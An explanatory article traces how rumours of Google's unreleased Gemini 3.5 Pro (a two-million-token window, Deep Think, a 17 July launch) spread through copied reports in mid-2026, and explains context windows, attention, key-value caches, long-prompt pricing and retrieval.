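# Gemini 3.5 Pro: the July 2026 reports of its features and release date

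## What Google had said about Gemini 3.5 Pro before July 2026

Gemini 3.5 Pro was a large AI model that Google announced in May 2026 and never released. On 6 July, @HarshithLucky3, a user of the social network X, wrote that Google would launch it on 17 July with a context window of two million tokens and a new "Deep Think" reasoning mode. The Chinese technology site IT之家 was among those that repeated the claims, in *谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro曝200万Tokens上下文，前端部分AI测试赶超Claude Fable 5* (2026). Google did not release the model on 17 July, and at the end of September it unveiled its next generation, Gemini 4.

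Google itself had told the public very little about the model by the time those claims spread.

### Tokens, context windows, Flash and Pro

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, AI systems that learn to predict text and can then answer questions, write software and summarise documents. They also take in images, sound and video. Anyone can use them in the Gemini app or Google Search, and developers pay to build them into their own programs.

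A language model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In *I/O 2026*, the edited transcript of a conference speech, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), calls tokens "the fundamental units of data our models process", a definition that also covers pictures and audio. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any attached documents and the conversation so far.

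Google sells most Gemini generations in more than one size. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper, and suit customers who want quick answers at low cost "without sacrificing too much cognitive power" (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Pro models are the larger, more capable flagships. By the spring of 2026, the price gap had narrowed. In May, the new Flash cost $1.50 per million tokens read and $9 per million written, against $2 and $12 for the newest Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the programmer Simon Willison (*Gemini 3.5 Flash*).

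### From internal use to general availability

Much of the confusion about Gemini 3.5 Pro came from people mixing up the several stages between a model that works inside Google and a product that anyone can buy.

At first, only Google's staff use the model, and outsiders know only what Google chooses to tell them, which they cannot check. Google then gives access to selected partners and testers. Google Cloud, the division that rents computing and AI to businesses, calls this kind of restricted access "early access" or "private preview" in its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). There is usually no public price or specification page yet, and what the public hears comes from leaks, such as a tester's screenshot or an unnamed model on Arena (formerly LMArena), a site where users compare two models' answers and vote.

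Outside developers can test a model in public preview, but Google can still change it. For example, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and released another version in May. It then posted an upgraded preview, which it said would become the "generally available, stable version" a couple of weeks later. The model reached general availability, the stage at which any customer can use it, on 17 June (Gelman, 2025, *Gemini momentum continues with launch of 2.5 Flash-Lite*). A developer who tested 2.5 Pro in April had therefore tested a different model from the one sold under the same name in late June.

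Google publishes a model's main specifications by the time it is generally available. Google Cloud's specification page for the new Flash model, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, gives the exact context window in tokens, the longest answer the model can write, the regions where it runs, its release date and a date before which Google will not retire it. DeepLearning.AI's article *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Google still did not disclose the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network, a rough measure of size), the training data and methods, or the details of the architecture.

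A model card is the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model, including the safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April 2025 that Google had released 2.5 Pro without one, which critics called a breach of the company's promises to the US government. So the lack of a model card for 3.5 Pro did not prove that nobody outside Google had the model.

All this makes "release date" ambiguous. The forecasting company FutureSearch took up the question in August in *When will Google DeepMind release Gemini 3.5 Pro to the general public* (2026). To make the question clear enough to answer, it had to exclude access for trusted testers, partner previews and access only for subscribers to the expensive Ultra plan.

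### The announcement of 19 May 2026

Many people expected Google to launch its new flagship model at I/O, the developer conference it holds every spring. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash instead and made it generally available the same day. The model had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens (usually rounded to one million) and could give answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Google made it the default model in the Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search.

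Google's *Gemini 3.5*, the blog post that accompanied the launch, has two sentences about the larger model. Google was "hard at work on 3.5 Pro", which was "already being used internally", and it looked forward to "rolling it out next month". Pichai's keynote was about as brief. In the edited transcript, he says the company is using the model internally, "it's showing great improvements, and it will be coming next month". He was more apologetic on stage, where he told the audience, "Give us until next month to get it to you," and a journalist in the hall heard groans, according to Business Insider's *Google Delayed the Gemini 3.5 Pro AI Model* (2026).

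Put together, the official facts about Gemini 3.5 Pro were these:

1. Google was building a model of that name, in the same family as 3.5 Flash.
2. Google's staff were already using it.
3. Pichai thought it showed great improvements. He gave no figure and named no test.
4. Google expected to release it in June. It named no day.

A possible fifth is in Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash, eyes token cost, performance balance*, which has Pichai saying that the model would go into Antigravity 2.0. This is Google's tool for developers who direct AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out a task in many steps. The remark isn't in Google's edited transcript, though it may have been cut.

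Neither the post nor the transcript gives a context window, price or test score for 3.5 Pro. The transcript mentions Deep Think only in a passage about tools for scientists. Within days, *Gemini 3.5 Pro*, an article on the programmers' site dev.to, correctly noted the lack of details: "No spec sheet, no benchmark card, no API preview, no pricing tier." (An API lets a developer's program call the model.) Willison guessed that the price would be higher than that of 3.1 Pro.

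Google also did not say which stage the model would reach in June. "Rolling it out" could equally have meant general availability or a public preview, which is how 2.5 Pro had started. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still labelled "Preview" in the independent test results that DeepLearning.AI quoted in May, three months after its launch. By 6 June, Tech Times' *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Nears June Launch With 2 Million Token Context* (2026) nevertheless described the model as "slated for general availability". Its headline already mentioned the two-million-token window and the Deep Think mode, a month before the post on X.

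### The claim that Vertex customers had a preview

Articles from May and June repeatedly said that selected business customers were already using 3.5 Pro through Vertex, Google Cloud's platform for AI models. Codersera's *Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), a guide on a company blog, described the model in late May as "still in limited Vertex preview". Enterprise DNA (2026), another company blog, repeated the claim after the June date had slipped.

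Google's announcement does not support the claim, since the post and the keynote mention only internal use. Google Cloud's release notes for the platform have no entry for 3.5 Pro between the conference and 30 June, though they have entries for 3.5 Flash on 19 May and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June. The name "Vertex AI" was also out of date, because Google had folded it into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform on 22 April. This is weak evidence against the claim, because many people still said "Vertex".

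The missing entry does not rule out a private test, because a company can test a model with a few customers under confidentiality and write nothing about it. But Google Cloud does sometimes list restricted releases in the notes. In April it announced a private preview of a networking product called Agent Gateway, and on 8 May it announced early access to a service for distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers. A preview of the flagship model would have been bigger news than either, though Google may also have had more reason to keep it quiet.

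By the middle of July, Google was testing 3.5 Pro and other models "with partners", according to a company statement quoted in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (Li, 2026). This makes an earlier test with cloud customers more plausible, but it does not show that one existed in May. Google never confirmed the Vertex story, which is best treated as a rumour.

### Why Google needed a new Pro

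The newest Pro model that customers could use in June was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dated from 19 February according to Neowin (2026). Google's newer Flash model, 3.5 Flash, had overtaken it on the work that most interested customers. On GDPval-AA, a test of practical office tasks that rates models in the way chess players are rated, 3.5 Flash scored 1,656 and 3.1 Pro scored 1,314. Pichai told the conference that the new Flash was better "across almost all benchmarks".

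The larger 3.1 Pro still beat 3.5 Flash on some tests. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026) lists higher scores for 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles (77.1% to 72.1%), on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions (44.4% to 40.2%), and on finding the right item in a text of 128,000 tokens (84.9% to 77.3%). A 3.5 Pro that kept those strengths and added 3.5 Flash's skill at coding and agent work would have been a clear step up. Without it, customers had to choose between an older Pro and a newer Flash that was better at some things and worse at others.

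*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found its standard set of tests cost more to run on 3.5 Flash than on 3.1 Pro, despite Flash's lower price per token.

When Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, it topped the Arena leaderboard with 1,501 points (Fortune, 2025). On 24 May 2026, Google's new Flash model ranked ninth for text and tenth for web development, while Anthropic's Claude Opus models held the top three places on both lists. Comparing a Flash model with a former flagship is a little unfair, but Flash was Google's latest launch. Business Insider's commentator blamed coding, where Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were winning over developers and bringing in large revenues, and guessed that Google was holding back 3.5 Pro to improve its coding.

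Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) took a calmer view. It reported that executives at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly described the race as close, and that leading with Flash suited a company that has to run its models inside products with billions of users. A model that is slightly weaker and four times as fast may well be worth more to Google Search than a flagship. But Google had also promised to release the flagship, and had named the month.

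### The move from June to July

In the last week of June, Business Insider reported that the launch had slipped to July. The Chinese site IT之家 summarized the report in detail on 25 June, in *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). According to Business Insider's unnamed sources, Google wanted more time to collect feedback from early testers, particularly examples of real business use, and to adjust the model in response. Some users could already try it through Antigravity and on Arena. The IT之家 summary does not mention Vertex.

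The same sources expected 3.5 Pro to improve at powering agents and at what IT之家 calls "long-text tasks". The Chinese phrase suggests long documents, but it may be a translation of an English phrase about tasks that take a long time, which is a different skill. No number accompanied the phrase, so it did not directly support the two-million-token figure.

Google had also used complaints about 3.5 Flash in its work on the larger model. Users had objected that Flash used up tokens too quickly, which raises costs for anyone who pays by the token. Measurements by Artificial Analysis were consistent with the complaint. In its headline, *为解决Token消耗短板，谷歌 Gemini 3.5 Pro 推迟至 7 月升级上线* (2026), the Chinese news site 环球网 gave this complaint as the reason for the delay. IT之家 more carefully attributed the delay to tester feedback in general and described the token complaint as one of the things Google had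 taken into account.

Enterprise DNA wrote that "multiple outlets" had confirmed the postponement, but IT之家 and 环球网 were both repeating Business Insider's report, so their articles add no independent evidence. June did end without the release of 3.5 Pro, which supported the report of a delay. The July target still rested on unnamed sources. Google had not announced a new date, and when Li wrote about the model in mid-July, there was still "no update on when to expect it".

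## The reports of 6 July 2026 and where they came from

At the start of July, Google had still not announced a launch date for Gemini 3.5 Pro. On Monday 6 July, an X account, two YouTube channels and a few technology sites reported one, along with a fairly full description of the model.

### What the reports claimed

Seven claims went round on 6 and 7 July:

1. Gemini 3.5 Pro would have a context window of two million tokens, about twice that of 3.5 Flash.
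2. It would have a Deep Think mode, in which it would spend more computation on reasoning before it answered.
3. Google would launch it on 17 July.
4. It would design better-looking web pages and be better at drawing in SVG, a format that stores a picture as written instructions, so that a language model can produce one as text.
5. It would run agent workflows, handing parts of a long job to "subagents".
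6. Google had thrown out the model's original base and repeated pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.
7. Google would price it to attract companies that watch their costs.

Each of the main reports included a different selection of the claims. IT之家 reported the first five but not the last two. *谷歌要放大招?*, by 卜 at the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, included the date, the design skills, the new base and the price, but not the context window figure or Deep Think.

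According to IT之家, the person behind the X account thought Gemini offered a stronger agent experience than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But 卜 quoted a leaker who thought Gemini still could not beat Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the hardest agent tasks.

### Who cited whom

IT之家 took its whole report from the X account @HarshithLucky3 and named no other source. The account had posted a screenshot, supposedly from Arena, in which Gemini 3.5 Pro drew a card reader better than Fable 5 did, and then two videos comparing web pages made by the two models. The posts are at least some evidence, since Business Insider had reported in June that some users could try the model on Arena. But Arena shows users two answers to a question, which could help them judge how well a model draws but not when it will launch.

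The other line of reports began on YouTube. Geeky Gadgets, a gadget news site, published an article headed "Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Leaks with 2 Million Context Window". AInauten News, which condenses AI news in German and English, summarised it the same day in *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Leaks with 2 Million Context Window* (2026), listing the article as its only source. Another AInauten summary gives the article's own source as World of AI, a YouTube channel. AInauten News rightly described the story as "heavily leak- and YouTube-driven", but it published at least four pages about it. Anyone searching for the two-million figure would therefore have found four AInauten results that all relied on the same Geeky Gadgets article and, through it, the same YouTube channel.

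Wallstreetcn also relied on Geeky Gadgets, but for claims that Geeky Gadgets had taken from a different channel, Universe of AI. These included the new base, which was supposed to fix weaknesses in mathematics, SVG drawing and image quality. Wallstreetcn also repeated Geeky Gadgets' claim that Google wanted the model to be good value for money, whereas AInauten noted that the article it summarised had no pricing. Geeky Gadgets had therefore probably run two articles, one from each channel. Wallstreetcn added some developers' tests from X relating to the model's drawing and web design.

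Geeky Gadgets often based its stories on YouTube videos. *Leaked Gemini 3.5 Pro Details Reveal Why Google is Falling Behind* (Horsey, 2026), published on 11 June, used Universe of AI for a story about the model's weak coding and reasoning. In mid-July, *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro is Reportedly Delayed by Coding Issues* (Horsey, 2026) drew on another YouTuber, Wes Roth. In August, *Google Reportedly Cancels Gemini 3.5 Pro for Gemini 4 Pivot* (Horsey, 2026) used Universe of AI again. This is a legitimate practice, and Horsey names the channel each time, but the articles can contain no better information than the videos.

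The site's reports about the price conflict. In June, Horsey's article, citing the Universe of AI channel, said the model would have a "higher price point" than its competitors' models. Less than four weeks later, the same site, citing the same channel, described it as the economical choice. Google may have changed its mind, but it had not announced a price at either time.

The Turkish software site Tamindir published Arda Özünaldım's article *Gemini 3.5 Pro, Aşırı Kalın Kitapları Tek Seferde Okuyabilecek* ("Gemini 3.5 Pro Will Be Able to Read Extremely Thick Books in One Go") at 13:28 Turkish time on 6 July. It appeared a little over an hour before Wallstreetcn's article and most of a day before IT之家's, so it copied neither. It mentions the context window, Deep Think, a cleaner design style and better SVG drawing, much the same selection as the X post and the World of AI story. Özünaldım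 introduced these details as the first information about the model to emerge, but other sites had been repeating the window and Deep Think for weeks.

By that evening the story was already becoming garbled as it spread. On a forum run by the phone brand iQOO, Jia (2026), in *Google's Next Big Move*, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would add sound effects and music "through Fable", which is a rival model from Anthropic. Jia also called Nano Banana Pro the "core engine" of the new Gemini, whereas Wallstreetcn had described it as an image generator that Google was building on the same base. The post carries a notice that it may contain AI-generated text, and it credits its pictures to two Indian newspapers, the Deccan Chronicle and the Economic Times, so the claims had probably passed through the Indian press as well.

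None of these outlets showed that it had its own source for the window, the launch date or the new base. Neither IT之家 nor Wallstreetcn named a Google employee or a document, nor did AInauten in its summaries. Business Insider's June report of the delay did rely on the outlet's own sources, but they gave no figure for the window.

It is unclear whether the X account or the YouTube channels came first, or whether they shared an informant. They agreed on the day, which nobody is known to have published before 6 July, so at least one of them probably got it from another or from a common source. They could have learned about the window and Deep Think from what was already public in June.

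### The same details a month earlier

The earliest known appearance of the two-million figure for this model is in a launch guide published on 28 May by Codersera, a firm that matches companies with remote software developers. The guide described 3.5 Pro as "expected to ship with a 2M-token input context window" but gave no source. On 19 May, before Google's keynote, Codersera's *Gemini 3.5 Pro & Flash* (2026) had told readers that no such model officially existed and that the name was a leak.

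The guide was fairly careful in other places. It said that Google had published no model card and that the confirmed number would come with the launch. It also said that the model would "almost certainly" have Deep Think. Here it gave a reason, which was an inference from the previous model: Gemini 3.1 Pro already had three levels of thinking, the highest of which switched on a smaller version of Deep Think. Another company's guide from about the same time, aimlapi.com's *Gemini 3.5 Pro: Everything You Need to Know* (2026), still called a thinking mode "The Open Question".

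But Codersera left out the caution in the short summary that opened its guide. There it wrote that the model "targets" a two-million-token window, Deep Think reasoning and "frontier multimodal" skills.

In its 6 June article, Tech Times reported under the heading "What Google Has Promised" that the company had "outlined an ambitious feature set". It then listed the same three items in the same order, with the same verb, and linked the context window figure to Codersera. Codersera had also predicted that subscribers to Google's $20 and $250 monthly plans would get the model first in the Gemini app, and Tech Times reported this prediction as Google's plan.

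Tech Times made the decisive change by presenting a recruitment firm's expectation as a promise by Google. It warned readers that the model's capabilities "remain Google's claims rather than verified performance", but Google had not made those claims. The article links to Google's announcement, which contains neither the figure nor a Deep Think mode for 3.5 Pro.

Other sites followed through June:

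- On 11 June, AETHER's *Gemini 3.5 Pro nears launch with a 2 million token memory* (2026), on a site about AI and office jobs, credited the figure to "TechTimes and others".
- AI Tools Insight (2026) gave its source as Google's keynote. The keynote has no such figure, and the site's description of the window as "the largest of any production frontier model" matches Codersera's wording exactly.
- Around 20 June, Karanjkar (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro: 2M Context, Deep Think, and the Post-Fable-5 Frontier*, stated both features as facts about a model that would go on general sale later that month.
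- On 5 July, the day before the reports, Noqta's *Gemini 3.5 Pro: 2M Context Window Developer Guide* (2026) put them at the head of a guide with sample code, for a model that its readers could not buy.

The Deep Think rumour is even older. An undated article on the site Aigazine describes a leak in which "Gemini 3.5 Pro" has a new Deep Think mode and scores about 80% on hard reasoning tests. The article calls OpenAI's GPT-5.2 unreleased. Since GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the article must be months older than Google's announcement, and the leak may have been about a different model.

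### How many sites can rest on one guess

By July, a reader could easily have found ten pages listing a two-million-token context window for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and their agreement could make the figure seem reliable.

The number of sites reporting a two-million-token window matters less than it seems, because some may have copied others. Suppose the odds of such a window start even, and a site with its own informant is three times as likely to report the figure if it is true as if it is false. One such report raises the odds to 3 to 1. Five reports from separate informants raise them to 243 to 1, since each multiplies the odds by three. If four of the five sites copied the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If the first site was guessing, its report adds only the evidence behind the guess.

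A site that checks a claim before repeating it adds support for it, but the evidence suggests that these sites didn't check, or checked only each other. Shared wording and shared doubtful details are both signs of copying. Codersera, Karanjkar and Noqta all report that the model was running in a preview for Vertex customers, which Google never confirmed. They could have heard that rumour independently, but copying is a simpler explanation, especially where a site names Tech Times or Codersera as its source.

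It was reasonable to guess two million tokens. FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) pointed out in June that Google had offered windows of that size with Gemini 1.5 Pro and an experimental version of 2.0 Pro. A larger window would also have set the new Pro apart from the new Flash. But Google had advertised two million as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and then kept that model at one million. Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash also had one million. FutureSearch put the chance of one million at 50% and of two million at 46%.

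However, its case for two million relied partly on "pervasive secondary reports and leaks," which were weaker evidence than the past models. If those reports all traced back to Codersera, they should count as a single guess.

The X account or World of AI may still have had separate confirmation in July, perhaps from a tester who had seen the limit in Google's software, but nobody published any. A screenshot of the model's settings or an entry for 3.5 Pro in Google's documentation, like the one for 3.5 Flash, would have helped. FutureSearch found in June that the official sources gave no context window for 3.5 Pro, and no Google document is known to have given one since. In July, the programmer behind mejba.me (2026) complained of finding no model card, published test results or confirmed price, but a paragraph later described the model as targeting two million tokens.

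### The date becomes "confirmed"

Reports of the launch date also went from calling it leaked to calling it confirmed within two days. In mid-June, FindSkill.ai's *Gemini 3.5 Pro: Release Date & What It Means for You* (2026) had advised readers to treat any blog with a specific launch date "with suspicion", because nobody outside Google knew it. The first stories of 6 July presented 17 July as a leak, and AInauten News added that Google had not confirmed it. On 8 July, Enterprise DNA, crediting Tech Times, wrote that "Google has now confirmed a target launch date".

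eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026) reported on 20 July that Google had announced no new release date as of mid-July. Enterprise DNA's article was careless about time in general. It described the model as "spending most of July" in a preview, though it was only 8 July.

Enterprise DNA also noted that the specifications in circulation were "consistent", but copied specifications usually are. The prices, however, differed. Enterprise DNA gave $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, the same as Tech Times' June article, which had explained the figure as roughly ten times the price of Flash. But ten times the output price of 3.5 Flash would have been $90, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost only a third more than 3.5 Flash. Codersera had expected $2 to $3 for input and $12 to $18 for output, much closer to the "good value" model of the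 Wallstreetcn story. Even CometAPI (2026), which had an interest in the launch because it resells access to Gemini models, called the July specifications "rumored".

The table gives the earliest source found for each claim, and what Google had confirmed by 17 July.

| Claim | Earliest source found | Official confirmation by 17 July |
|---|---|---|
| Two-million-token window | Codersera, 28 May, as an expectation | None |
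| Deep Think mode | Aigazine, undated, possibly about another model; then Codersera, 28 May, as an inference | None for 3.5 Pro |
| Launch on 17 July | @HarshithLucky3 and Geeky Gadgets (citing World of AI), both 6 July | None |
| Better interface design and SVG drawing | @HarshithLucky3 and Geeky Gadgets, both 6 July | None; Pichai had spoken only of "great improvements" |
| Agent workflows | aimlapi.com, late May | None in detail; Pichai reportedly said in May that the model would go into Antigravity |
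| Newly pre-trained base | Geeky Gadgets, by 6 July, citing YouTube channels | None |
| Price for cost-conscious firms | Codersera, 28 May, as an expectation of $2–3 and $12–18 | None |

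## What a two-million-token context window holds and what it costs

A two-million-token window would have been about twice the size of the one Google already sold with 3.5 Flash. Google publishes its conversion rates and charges by the token, so the window's capacity in books and code, and the cost of filling it, can be calculated fairly exactly.

### Books

Google's developer guide *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so two million tokens equal about 1.2 to 1.6 million words.

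*War and Peace* has around 580,000 words in English translation. At Google's ratio that is 725,000 to 970,000 tokens, so the novel already fits in a one-million-token window. The Turkish headline of 6 July about reading extremely thick books in one go would have been just as true of 3.5 Flash. After Gemini first reached a million tokens, Ian Beaver, chief scientist at the software company Verint, said in TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers* that a user could "comfortably" send in all of *War and Peace*, but that he wasn't sure how widely useful this would be.

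The extra million tokens start to matter with series of novels. The seven Harry Potter books total nearly 1.1 million words, which is too long for one million tokens but fits in two million. Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, at about 1.27 million words, fits in two million tokens at 70 words per 100 tokens but not at 60.

| Material | Tokens, roughly | Fits in one million? | Fits in two million? |
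|---|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | 0.73–0.97 million | Yes | Yes |
| All seven Harry Potter books | 1.35–1.8 million | No | Yes |
| *In Search of Lost Time* | 1.6–2.1 million | No | Probably |
| 80,000 lines of code, 80 characters each | 1.6 million | No | Yes |
| Ten hours of recorded speech | 1.15 million | No | Yes |
| A two-hour film | 1.9 million or more | No | Borderline |

### Code, sound and video

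Google's figures for code vary. *Long context*, Google's guide for developers, equates one million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters, which would make 100,000 lines at two million. Google's page advertising the Gemini app puts one million tokens at 30,000 lines. By either figure, two million tokens would hold a medium-sized program but only a small part of a large commercial one, since those run to millions of lines.

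Codersera, whose guide was the earliest known source of the two-million figure, said the window would hold a codebase of about 150,000 lines "plus its tests and docs". That allows about 13 tokens per line before counting the tests and docs, while Google's figure implies 20.

Google counts audio at 32 tokens a second, or about 115,000 an hour, so two million tokens would hold around 17 hours. The official limit for 3.5 Flash is about 8.4 hours. When Google first sold a two-million-token window, in 2024, it advertised 22 hours of audio, which works out at about 25 tokens a second. How much material a window holds therefore depends on how many tokens the model uses to represent it.

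Video uses up tokens fastest. Google Cloud limits 3.5 Flash to about 45 minutes of video with sound or an hour without, so a window twice as large would hold about an hour and a half or two hours. Codersera's estimate of "~30 minutes" for two million tokens was a mistake, since its own rate of 18,000 tokens a minute gives 111 minutes.

Google has since found another way to fit in long videos, which it calls agentic processing. The model loads only the parts of the transcript, pictures and sound needed to answer the question. Google estimates that this might reduce a one-hour lecture from 1.08 million tokens to 108,000. For anyone with a lot of video, that reduction is far more useful than a doubled window.

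Customers who run agents probably had the most to gain from a two-million-token window. An agent's window fills with instructions, file contents and a record of everything the agent has done so far, and a long job can use a million tokens.

### How a model reads a long text

Google has not published the details of Gemini's design, but *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* identifies the Flash model as a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer includes a calculation called attention, which brings in information from other tokens:

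1. For each token, the model computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query represents what information would help to interpret the token, the key represents what kind of information the token can offer, and the value is that information.
2. The model compares the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. Each comparison gives a score.
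3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one.
4. It averages the values using these weights, and uses the result to update the token's own list of numbers.

If the token is "she", for example, a high weight on a name three pages earlier can link the pronoun to that person. A layer runs many copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel, and each can capture a different kind of connection.

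The second step accounts for the heavy computation. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so a text of *n* tokens needs *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons. For a single head in a single layer, that is about 500 billion comparisons for one million tokens and about two trillion, four times as many, for two million.

The total cost of reading doesn't quite quadruple, because the rest of each layer handles every token separately, and that work only doubles. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta published in 2024, can serve as an example, since its design is public. It has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters. Attention takes up less than half of its computation until the text reaches roughly 100,000 tokens. Going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 therefore makes reading about 2.2 times as expensive, whereas going from one million to two million would make it about 3.8 times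 as expensive. (The second case is hypothetical, as the model accepts only 128,000 tokens.)

### The key-value cache

Once the model has read the text, it writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, it again needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them each time would be absurdly wasteful, so the computer keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is:

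2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. The head dimension is the number of entries in each of those lists. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. That makes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

This is about 0.33 megabytes for each token, which represents about four characters of text. The cache would take 328 gigabytes at one million tokens and 655 gigabytes at two million. The model's parameters take only about 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one customer's two-million-token prompt would fill more than eight of them.

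Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, not with its square. But the computer has to go through the cache again for every token it writes, so a long prompt not only takes longer to process but also slows down the answer.

### Ways to make long texts cheaper

Gemini almost certainly needs much less memory than this, because engineers have found several ways to shrink both the cache and the computation.

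The Llama figure already includes one of them, grouped-query attention. Each layer of the model has 64 query heads, and each group of eight shares one set of keys and values. If every head had its own set, the cache at two million tokens would be over five terabytes.

A second method is local attention, in which most layers compare a token only with the tokens shortly before it. Google's open model Gemma 3, from March 2025, has five layers that cover only the last 1,024 tokens for every one that covers the whole text. In a model the size of Llama, that ratio would cut the cache at two million tokens from 655 gigabytes to about 110. Google hasn't disclosed whether Gemini works the same way.

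In sparse attention, the model selects which earlier tokens to compare in full and skips the others. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a version that makes a quick comparison with every earlier token, then a full one only with the best matches. The number of quick comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), a launch announcement from an American start-up, describes a method in which the computation for selecting tokens also grows only in proportion to the length. At four million tokens, each attention layer needs 575 times less computation to read the text than it would with ordinary grouped-query attention. The model starts its answer after about 10 seconds with one million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with four million, so the delay grows only slightly faster than the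 input.

Sparse attention saves computation, but the model still has to store something for every earlier token, because it might need any of them. Compression reduces this storage, for example by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at one million tokens, the larger version of this 2026 model needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per new token that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. The cache is about 2% of the size of one that uses grouped-query attention with eight heads, as Llama does. Two per cent of 655 gigabytes is about 13 gigabytes, which fits easily on one chip. The comparison is rough because the models differ in their number of layers.

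A company like Google could therefore easily have built a two-million-token window in July 2026. That makes the reports plausible but doesn't confirm them, since Google would have had the same technology even if it had planned to stay at one million.

### The price of one full prompt

Google charged $1.50 per million input tokens for 3.5 Flash, however long the prompt. If the model had accepted two million tokens, filling the window would have cost $3. A 1,000-word answer would have added little more than a cent, plus the cost of any reasoning tokens.

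Google charges more per token for long prompts to its Pro models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the input price doubles from $2 to $4 per million tokens when the prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, and the output price rises from $12 to $18. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* specifies that the higher rates apply to every token, not just those above the threshold. The input charge is therefore 40 cents for a 200,000-token prompt but about 80 cents for one that is a word longer. Google's rival xAI also charges higher rates above 200,000 tokens, according to its *Grok 4.20*.

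The table applies the two rumoured rates for 3.5 Pro to a full window, next to the official rates for the older models.

| Model and source of the rate | Status | Input price per million tokens | Two million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Official, but the window is half that size | $1.50 | $3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, over 200,000 tokens | Official, but the window is half that size | $4 | $8 |
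| Gemini 3.5 Pro, Codersera | Rumour | $2–3 | $4–6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, Tech Times | Rumour | $15 | $30 |

Neither rumour included a surcharge for long prompts. If Google had doubled the price for them, as it did with 3.1 Pro, a full prompt would have cost $8 to $12 at Codersera's rate and $60 at the Tech Times rate. The lower rumour is much easier to believe. FutureSearch expected Pro's $2 price for shorter prompts to rise modestly, because Google had just tripled the price of Flash to $1.50 and Pro would otherwise have cost little more than Flash.

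The customer pays full price for the whole text with every question unless Google stores it through context caching, which lets the model reuse text it has already processed. For 3.5 Flash, cached tokens cost $0.15 per million, a tenth of the normal price, plus $1 per million tokens for each hour of storage.

Google's guide gives the example of a customer who wants 100 separate facts from a long text, each as accurately as possible, and would probably have to send 100 requests. At Flash prices, 100 requests of two million tokens each cost $300. Caching reduces the total to $34.70: $3 for the first request, 30 cents for each of the other 99, and $2 for an hour's storage. Storing the text saves money if the next question comes within about 80 minutes.

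### Sending only the relevant passages

Most questions about a long document require only part of it. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a developer splits the documents into short passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages that seem most relevant and sends only those to the model.

Twenty passages of 500 tokens make a 10,000-token prompt, which costs 1.5 cents at the price of 3.5 Flash. A two-million-token prompt costs 200 times as much. At the rumoured $15 rate, the two prompts would cost 15 cents and $30. The shorter prompt also gets an answer sooner, and the collection the passages come from can be far larger than any context window.

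But the search can miss something. Subquadratic, which sells long context windows, makes the fair point that retrieval and summarising both risk discarding information before it is clear whether the model needs it. Retrieval works well for a question such as "What is the notice period in the Leeds lease?" but badly for "Do any of these 300 contracts contradict each other?", because no passage looks like the question and the answer depends on comparing all the contracts. A model can search in several rounds and follow up what it finds, which often helps but takes longer and costs more.

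Google's favourite example of a task for a long window is translating Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. Researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences, and it learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. It would be hard to know in advance which pages of the grammar would help translate a given sentence, but all of the material fits easily in one million tokens.

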